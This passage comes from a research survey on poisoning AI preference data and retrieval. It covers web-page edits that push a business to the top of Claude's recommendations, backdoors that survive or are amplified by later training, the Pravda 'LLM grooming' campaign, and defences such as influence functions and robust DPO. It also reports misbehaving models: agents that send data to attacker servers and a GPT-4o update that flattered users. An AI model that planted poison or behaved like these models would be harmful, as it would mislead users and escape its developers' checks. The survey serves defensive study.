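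A coordinated group that attacked only notes with one slant began to do damage when it made up about 5% of raters. At 20%, it suppressed all the helpful notes it targeted, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targets ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

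X's data include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. That figure overstates the difficulty for a real campaign, which would send its members to the notes it wanted to bury, whereas the simulation scattered its bad raters across notes at random. On the other hand, the simulation assumed attackers always knew which notes were truly helpful, and X could notice a sudden fall in published notes with one slant. Truong and colleagues caution that spotting such a fall requires knowing each note's slant, which the algorithm estimates less accurately during an attack.

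A model trained on these scores would treat suppressed notes as bad ones. A successful campaign could therefore teach an AI writer to avoid accurate corrections that embarrass one side, even though each vote in the campaign looks like ordinary disagreement. No experiment has yet tested whether training has this effect. Truong and colleagues measured whether notes were published, but didn't train a model.

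### Web pages in place of ratings

An AI assistant that searches the web and lists the five best hotels is also a recommender, but it gets its information about the hotels from web pages instead of user profiles. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested how much one manipulated page can change such a list. They asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities, and saved the pages that the search returned. For each question, they picked a real business that was missing from the list or at the bottom of it. An attacking model then edited one saved page and revised the edit based on where the business ranked, up to 20 times.

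The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Only 12 of these succeeded at the first attempt, and the other 50 took trial and error. The business never came first in 160 repeats with the original pages. When the researchers reused the 62 successful edits in new sessions, it came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

Plain statements worked better than commands. In the four largest tests, edits that added favourable claims or rankings to the visible text reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions to the model did so in 2 of 12. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss the added claims and rankings, which look much like ordinary advertising.

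These trials cover only eight combinations of question and model, and the model always read the edited page, which a live search might not return. Caville and colleagues also did not train a model on the answers. The result matters for preference data because pipelines such as Yan and colleagues' medical one use search-based answers as the chosen responses. If a developer built preference pairs that way from requests for recommendations, a page that gets a hotel ranked first would also put that hotel first in a chosen answer.

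### How far the comparison with alignment data holds

Recommender systems and preference datasets both accept judgements from strangers. Niche products and obscure forum questions attract so few of these judgements that a handful of fake ones can decide the outcome.

A fake profile affects the items it rates and a few related ones, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from forum votes to prompts on other subjects. A planted preference could therefore spread further than the effects of a fake profile, or millions of unrelated preference pairs could dilute it.

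Attackers also get faster feedback from a recommender system than from a language model. A shop updates its recommendations quickly, and anyone with an ordinary account can check whether an item has risen. SIREN depends on such checks. Someone who plants votes or posts to influence a language model may wait months for the next release, without knowing whether the developer collected them. Even if the new model favours the attacker's product, any of its many training stages could be the reason. Attacks that work by trial and error are therefore much less effective against language models. Attacks planned on a copy of the data, like those of Li and Mao, still work in principle when the dataset is public.

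Slow updates also hurt the defender, who can't remove poison from a released model as quickly as a shop can delete fake profiles.

The best defences from recommender research require a record of who gave each rating. Profile detection compares accounts, and Community Notes gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. SHP and WorldPM build their pairs from vote totals, which are the same whether five votes came from five strangers or from one person with five accounts. A chatbot company can record which account gave each rating, so it could use both defences before turning its users' ratings into preference pairs.

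## Whether poison survives from a planted document to the trained model

A planted web page can change what a language model favours only if it gets through a series of steps that other people control. When a developer builds preference pairs from answers written with web search, the steps are:

1. The search tool fetches the page for a training prompt.
2. The model writing the answer repeats the page's claim.
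3. A judge or a fixed rule marks that answer as chosen.
4. The pair passes the developer's filters.
5. Preference training makes the model favour the claim in its own answers.
6. Later training leaves that preference in place.

No published study appears to have followed a planted page through all six steps. PoisonedRAG and similar experiments end when the model writes its answer, while Best-of-Venom and similar studies start from finished preference pairs. A single step can also contain several smaller ones. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) treats search as a pipeline that splits documents into passages, retrieves some and reranks them, so a planted text can score well with the retriever and still never reach the model.

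### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured these success rates in a real preference pipeline, so the percentages below are invented. They are for a hypothetical set of 100,000 prompts, each yielding one preference pair, and a poisoning campaign about a single topic, such as which web browser to install.

| Condition | Assumed rate | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt concerns the topic | 0.5% | 500 |
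| The search fetches a planted page | 60% | 300 |
| The answer repeats the planted claim | 80% | 240 |
| The answer becomes the chosen one | 50% | 120 |
| The pair passes the filters | 70% | 84 |

The 84 poisoned pairs are 0.084% of the dataset, but they are 17% of the 500 pairs about browsers.

At the smaller figure, a developer who reads 1,000 random pairs has a 43% chance of finding no poison. That poisoning rate is also far below the 0.5% to 5% that most of the successful attacks on preference data needed, although many of those attacks aimed at behaviour across all subjects.

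The larger figure matters more for what the model learns about browsers, because pairs about cooking or algebra contain little evidence about them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, thousands of honest ratings on other subjects did not undo the attack. A developer who reads 20 pairs about browsers has a 97% chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair, but they would need to know which topic to check.

If the judge chooses the answer with the planted claim half the time, as assumed, the claim also appears in 120 rejected answers, and 84 of these remain if the filters treat chosen and rejected cases alike. These pairs train the model away from the claim. In a pipeline like RACE-Align, where the answer based on web material is always the chosen one, the rate is 100%. That leaves 168 poisoned pairs, or 34% of the pairs on the topic, all of which train the model toward the claim.

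Only the rates for fetching and repeating a claim can be compared closely with experimental results. Their combined rate here is 48%, while Qian's attack, which used a text written for each question, succeeded on 57.5% of questions.

### Why the steps may not be independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Suppose half of the browser questions are obscure and the other half are well covered by honest pages. On the obscure ones, the judge prefers the planted answer 80% of the time and the filters let everything through. On the others, the judge prefers the planted answer 20% of the time and the filters let 40% through. The averages are still 50% and 70%, but 106 poisoned pairs get through instead of 84.

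The link could also work against the attacker, because the judge might prefer a sensational claim that the filters then reject. If the filters pass 40% of the answers that the judge tends to prefer and all of the others, only 62 pairs remain.

A judge that searches the web may read the same planted page that misled the model writing the answer, so the two steps may not be independent. The pairs aren't independent either, since one page can supply the answer to hundreds of prompts. If the search tool never visits the attacker's site, the campaign yields none of the expected 84 pairs. An average of 84 could therefore come from a campaign that usually yields no pairs but occasionally yields far more than 84.

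### Poison that rarely comes up

The strongest evidence that poison does not survive concerns the first row of the table. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model. The researchers poisoned Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning, had it answer ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the attacker's text.

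The poisoned models rarely gave poisoned answers to ordinary questions. One model had learned a false value for a mathematical constant so thoroughly that the attack succeeded on every test question, yet it gave that value in only 0.22% of its answers to ordinary questions. The paper's text reports the share of poisoned answers as below 0.1%, but its tables show 0% to 1.1% for the standard attacks, with most results below 0.3%.

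Liang and colleagues attribute this to the queries, which the attacker doesn't control. They analysed more than four million queries from public training datasets and found that at most 0.24% in any dataset concerned the poisoned topics. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used in many of the attacks in earlier sections, the figure was 0.23%, or about 370 queries. The 0.5% assumed in the browser example is therefore high for a narrow topic. Liang and colleagues also argue that poisoning as much as 40% of the first model's training data wouldn't help the attacker, because the topic would come up just as rarely.

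They then designed an attack that works on any topic. They inserted the attacker's sentence into answers to unrelated questions, instead of adding separate examples about the target, and chose places where the text could plausibly continue in many ways. In some versions, a language model wrote linking text around the sentence. With 2% of the training examples altered, the sentence appeared in 14% to 58% of the synthetic answers when it had linking text, and in up to 88% in a version without it. The researchers also trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's answers. The new attack kept its success rate, while the success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation.

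These percentages overstate how persuasive the synthetic data would be, because they count any answer that contains the sentence. In one published example, the model gives the false constant and then explains that the number is really π. The attacker must also be able to edit other people's answers, which the author of a web page can't do. Readers would probably notice a travel plan for Africa interrupted by an insult to an American politician.

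Live web search has advantages for an attacker over a poisoned generator. The generator has to learn a claim in one round of training before it can pass the claim to the next model, whereas a search tool can bring the claim to an unpoisoned model as soon as a page containing it is indexed. If the training questions are public, as they were for RACE-Align, the attacker can also write pages to match them.

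In both cases, a rare topic still limits the poison's share of the whole dataset, but not its share of the pairs on that topic. The model with the false constant shows how much the two shares can differ.

### From a web page to a trained agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, came closest to testing the whole path from planted document to trained model. They studied agents, models that carry out tasks by operating a web browser or other software. Developers can train a small agent cheaply by letting a larger model explore websites, recording what it does, and fine-tuning the small model on the records.

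The researchers hid an instruction in pages that the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, visited while exploring. The instruction was to send information to an outside server. A second copy of the model then described the task each record seemed to show, and a third copy scored whether the actions made sense for that task. Only records with high scores went into the training data. The planted text therefore had to influence a model and pass two automatic checks, much as a planted page would in a preference pipeline. Of the 54,000 examples in the final dataset, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned.

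When the same instruction appeared on a page, Llama-3.1-8B sent information to the server on 41% of test tasks before fine-tuning on this data and 92% after. In a second experiment, on customer service for a simulated shop, the instruction appeared in the output of a software tool, and 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 raised the rate from 17% to 100%. Both agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have seen an improvement.

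The shop experiment also shows that an attack's effect isn't proportional to the number of poisoned examples that survive. When Boisvert and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. With a threshold this steep, a filter that removes a fifth of the poison could stop an attack, or make no difference if the attacker has supplied enough to stay above the threshold.

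This is good evidence that text on a web page can pass through automated data collection and change a model's weights, but weaker evidence about preference pairs. The researchers placed the instruction on pages the model was already visiting, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get a page visited. They also planted a command instead of a false claim, and the trained agent misbehaved when that command appeared again. This is a backdoor, and the agent's general preferences may not have changed.

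The agents also learned through supervised fine-tuning, which transmitted the BenchDoor backdoors far better than DPO did.

### When later training removes the poison

Poison also has to outlast any later training. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as how well an attack keeps affecting a model under new conditions, such as further fine-tuning on clean data.

In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests would persist through later training. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, the backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or RLHF, then reduced its success rate to almost zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

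The backdoor came back if the preference data was poisoned as well. The table gives results for DPO on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The total number of poisoned examples is an estimate that assumes the researchers used all roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF.

| Poisoned share of refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
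| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | About 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare budgets by adding the two percentages, treating 0.5% plus 1% as equal to 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Splitting the poison between the stages took almost a third fewer poisoned examples than putting it all into the preference pairs, which makes their case stronger. The attack in the last row, which they describe as having a larger budget than the one above it, used fewer examples.

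The poisoned DPO data reached 92.8% alone, contrary to their claim that each attack looks negligible by itself. The claim does hold for RLHF, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. With 2% of the refusals also poisoned, the backdoor returned in the larger models but not in Qwen3-1.7B. Poisoned fine-tuning probably produces a language model that readily writes harmful answers, which Rando and Tramèr's attacker lacked.

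The order of the stages also mattered. When the researchers put a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned RLHF, the backdoor didn't return. A backdoor planted during DPO lasted better and was still measurable after RLHF, though the reward model in that test was also poisoned. They didn't report what clean RLHF does to poisoned DPO, which is the case that matters most for a planted page.

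### When later training keeps or strengthens it

Clean preference training doesn't remove every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Some of the planted documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The models then went through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

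The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, gave the attacker's command on 92.0% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so even an independent 8% chance on each attempt would produce a score of 93%. The final score was only 10.5% for a rarer trigger, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

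Both studies used DPO on preferences about harmlessness, so the method alone doesn't explain why one backdoor vanished and the other stayed. The difference more likely comes from what the preferences covered. They directly penalise compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues had planted, but contain little about which command suits a file path, so training on them didn't counteract Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

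Later training can strengthen a hidden behaviour that earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples that taught it to forward questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, it did this on at most 0.2% of prompts, rarely enough that a test could miss it. But the server returned correct answers, so the model scored better when it used them, and reinforcement learning on clean data strengthened the behaviour. The rate rose to nearly 100% on the training prompts and about 20% on new ones.

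In another version, the server's replies also included an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer. On 103 new questions about printers, the share of answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the model no longer needed to contact the server to mention it. The developer's reinforcement learning data and reward were clean throughout. This shift in the model's recommendations is much closer to a change in values than a secret trigger is.

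The attack requires that the model have internet access during training and that the earlier poison be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning didn't amplify the habit. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also learned to contact the server, but it refused to copy the advertisement, which it described as an attempt to make it promote a product.

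Later training on harmlessness would probably do little to remove a preference for a certain browser, because that data has nothing to do with browsers. Honest preference pairs about browsers would weaken the preference. No experiment has tested this with a preference that came from a planted page.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Sanderson and colleagues argue that poisoned preferences cannot enter the later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because the model writes the answers and a program scores them, without any labels from outsiders. They make this argument about GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. But the argument holds only when a program scores the answers, since GRPO can also use a reward model trained on preference pairs.

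Guo, Shi and colleagues showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026) that such training can still give a model a backdoor. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They added 200 prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without changing the checking program. Each added prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so a model that refused would tend to stop before solving the problem and receive no reward. Across five models and three kinds of task, the rate of harmful answers to triggered prompts rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. The same number of added prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

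The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues poisoned the prompts, whereas Sanderson and colleagues were discussing labels. Someone who only publishes web pages usually can't add prompts to a developer's training set. Guo and colleagues also used long sets of instructions as triggers, which they acknowledge are easier to detect than a short phrase. Among the training methods they compared, RLHF was the hardest to poison and supervised fine-tuning was the easiest, needing only about 50 examples.

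Training on checkable tasks may not remove a preference that a model has already learned. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on an agent whose fine-tuning data they had poisoned directly. They gave it three passes of GRPO over 200 clean customer service tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. A program that checks whether a task is complete, or whether code runs, doesn't penalize a preference that has no effect on the result.

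If the checker relies on saved web pages, as the verifier in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does, a planted page can directly influence the checking stage.

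## Incidents and observations in deployed systems

Evidence of poisoning in deployed systems is fragmentary. Someone announces a campaign, a search assistant repeats a hoax, or a company withdraws a model that behaves oddly. A case can show intent to poison, retrieval of poisoned text, or a change in a trained model, but journalists often conflate these.

### Open campaigns against AI

Poison Fountain shows an intent to poison training data, but so far nothing more. The project launched in January 2026 and gives website owners hidden links to put in their pages, which are meant to lead the crawlers that collect web text for AI companies to an endless supply of corrupted data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The stated aim on the project's website is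 "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The number of participating sites is unknown, and Landymore reports no effect on any model. Buggy code would in any case make a model worse at programming without changing its preferences, and it would most likely enter through pretraining.

The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, and the site WKNA49 then published it as news. Later that month, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which generates short answers to search queries, showed users an answer stating that Trump was dead. The answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).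 DuckDuckGo described its assistant as "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

This case involves retrieval. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes its answer from what it finds, so the underlying model didn't have to learn anything about Trump. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls the answer a hallucination, which is misleading because the assistant repeated what its source stated. The detour through WKNA49 is worrying because a developer who excluded the Reddit group from a retrieval corpus would still have collected the article.

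How soon a chatbot repeats planted text can help show whether the text came from training or from a web search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist based the ranking on an invented championship and took first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims. That is too fast for a new round of training, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

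### The Pravda network

The most closely studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that it had 150 sites. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counted roughly 90, with more than six million articles. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming".

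The evidence of intent is indirect. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't establish that the people who run the network share that ambition.

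An audit by Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from October 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each, and found that 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. The study criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, asking obscure ones, and counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

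NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint audit with NewsGuard, tested the six most used chatbots in the United States. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election.

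| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers that repeat the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same, from widely debunked to very obscure | Answers that support the claim | 5% |
| NPR | 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran | Answers that debunk the claim | About 75% |
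| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Answers that repeat the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Answers that cite a source a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Mistral's answers were also inconsistent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, it sometimes answered yes, sometimes answered that there was no evidence, and sometimes reported the Russian claim with or without a caveat.

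Obscure questions clearly lead to more Pravda citations. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, all 34 came in response to narrow questions. The researchers conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than grooming, because they would expect successful grooming to show up across every kind of question.

That reasoning is weak, because the two explanations are compatible. In the retrieval experiments, planted texts did best where few genuine pages competed with them, so an attacker who knew this would choose obscure subjects. The researchers acknowledge that somebody can create a data void artificially. Their results are, however, evidence against the idea that the network has changed how chatbots answer ordinary questions about Russia.

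The Latvian study fits neither explanation well. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. These sources turned up most often on well-documented subjects, and their share didn't rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources in Russian. Most of the answers were factual, so these citations are a much milder problem than repeated falsehoods.

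NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search results, which the other audits did not do. Chatbots left a false claim completely unchallenged less often than a first page of search links did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, which is a fair objection to nearly all of these audits. It also suggests that few prompts in a preference dataset would pick up Pravda material.

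### Why blocking the sites may not be enough

GDI tested a remedy on Claude by having its search skip a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers without the list and behind one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim changed little (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but 34 answers are too few to rule out a real benefit.

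One possible reason is that the claims had already spread elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, in 44 languages. ISD found links on hundreds of media pages. Some Community Notes on X also cited the network, either to debunk a Kremlin claim or to support one. A pipeline that uses Wikipedia or highly rated notes as trusted sources could therefore take in a Pravda claim without crawling a Pravda site.

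### State media in training data

Audits of search-based answers do not show whether any of this text has changed a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, though each monthly release contains about two billion items.

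Developers also filter what they take from Common Crawl. DFRLab tested what had reached Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether Pravda text has entered any model. Reproducing an article also doesn't show that a model would present its claims as true.

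*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that planted text survives collection and filtering on about 0.13% of the web pages where an attacker tries to leave a comment. Some developers now exclude the Pravda network by name. For example, the training data for the model described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) leaves out sites under EU sanctions, including Pravda's.

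The best evidence that state-controlled text can change a model comes from a study of Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b extra pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

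Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audits on 2026 models and found the same slant in all of them.

A slant that ordinary users encounter without typing a trigger is a change in values in the sense used here. But Chinese newspapers write for Chinese readers, and nobody need have intended an effect on AI. The slant also entered through pretraining, not preference data. For the commercial models, the cause remains an inference. The researchers concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, because companies disclose so little.

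### User ratings and the flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. User feedback had helped to cause the change, and no attacker was involved. OpenAI explains the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

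OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so changing only the weight of the ratings makes training favor flattery.

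The ratings may not have been the main cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy partly because they resembled the training. Before release, the company tested the update on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage. The results were good, which would be expected if people like flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt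 that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let personality or honesty problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

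The episode confirms that ratings can change a deployed model, which is why *LLM Hypnosis* cites it. It is much weaker evidence of how many fake ratings an attacker would need, because honest users pushed the model towards flattery on every subject and in numbers that a few hundred accounts could not match.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

None of these incidents is known to involve a released model with poisoned preference data. This offers little reassurance because such poisoning is hard to spot. Auditors could count Pravda citations because search-based answers list their sources, but a preference learned in training has no listed source. Outsiders usually can't inspect the preference data either, since companies rarely publish it.

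The remaining option is to detect the change in the model's answers. ChatGPT's flattery got through OpenAI's tests even though it affected conversations of every kind. Suppose poison raised the share of answers that recommend a certain browser from 20% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,100 answers about browsers from each version of the model. A tester who didn't know which subject the poison targeted and checked 1,000 subjects would get around 50 false alarms. Even a real difference would not prove poisoning, because each new version also changes for unrelated reasons.

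A company that found poisoned data might prefer to fix it quietly. If a successful attack had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the absence of reports would lower the odds that one had occurred by only a tenth.

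## Tests of defences for preference data

Poison is hard to spot in a finished model's answers, so a developer has good reason to check the preference data before training on it. The simplest check is to compare the preference labels with the scores of a reward model the developer already trusts.

### Checking pairs against a trusted reward model

The trusted model scores both answers in each pair, and the developer drops or reverses the pairs where the rejected answer scores higher. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people agreed with only 57% to 61% of the labels that a single reward model reversed, but with 92% when the researchers combined two reward models.

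That test included no planted poison, and two earlier attacks suggest how poison could get through. RankPoison flips the labels on pairs whose answers have nearly equal scores, where a reward model's preference means little. In Best-of-Venom's Reddit data, even a clean reward model usually preferred the planted answer to the best original reply, and most of the planted pairs compared it with a worse reply than that.

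Stricter filters discard a lot of honest data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The filter kept 11.8% of 92,840 pairs from two public datasets, even though no attacker was involved. In one dataset, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because labellers had marked the safer of two answers and both could be harmful. This filter would catch a flipped label that rewards a harmful answer, but it would pass a safe answer that also promotes a brand if the rejected answer was unsafe.

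### Tracing harm to individual pairs

An influence function estimates how much one training example changed a model, without retraining it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. (This Min is not the one who studied vote rigging.) The influence of pair $i$ is

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

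where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that pair, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted pairs, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers in one test and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. Influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each pair.

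Even at an AUC of 0.80, a filter can flag more honest pairs than flipped ones. If the scores of flipped and honest pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the honest pairs catches about 46% of the flipped ones. In the length test, that would be roughly 450 of the 984 flipped pairs, along with 1,400 honest ones.

The method also found real errors. When people checked the 100 most suspicious pairs in the original dataset, they judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. A developer who investigates the flagged pairs will therefore find many ordinary mistakes and could miss a few deliberate ones among them.

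Influence scores depend heavily on the trusted pairs. Fifty pairs were enough to detect the bias, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. The developer must also know which bias to look for. Trusted pairs with concise chosen answers help detect labels that favour length, but they would probably reveal little about labels that favour a particular browser. The study simulated biased labellers and didn't test an attacker who chooses which labels to flip to avoid detection.

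### Limits on each contributor

A developer can also cap how many preference pairs one account or source supplies, much as OpenAI capped the number of prompts per user for InstructGPT. No published study appears to have tested such a cap by training a language model on poisoned data with and without it.

If a cap limits each account to 20 pairs, poisoning 1% of a 100,000-pair dataset takes 50 accounts. But five accounts could supply all 84 poisoned pairs in the earlier example of a campaign about browsers. A cap would therefore have to apply to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. Using different sources for the reward model and for fine-tuning similarly limits the influence of any one source, and it held back the Best-of-Venom attack in a simulation.

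### Robust DPO

A developer can limit the damage from false labels without knowing which ones are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai build on their earlier result that flipping a pair's label in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, $\beta d$. The length of this vector is the pair's impact score, $s=\beta\|d\|$. A flip reverses $d$ without changing its length, so the developer gets the right score even for a pair an attacker has already flipped.

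The method has three steps:

1. Choose $K$, the largest number of flips to guard against.
2. Rank all the pairs by impact score.
3. Run DPO without the $K$ highest-scoring pairs (Trim-K), or keep them at reduced weight (Soft-Trim-K).

Soft-Trim-K gives the pair at rank $r$ in the top $K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. The highest-scoring pair therefore gets the least weight, and a larger $\tau$ reduces the weights less.

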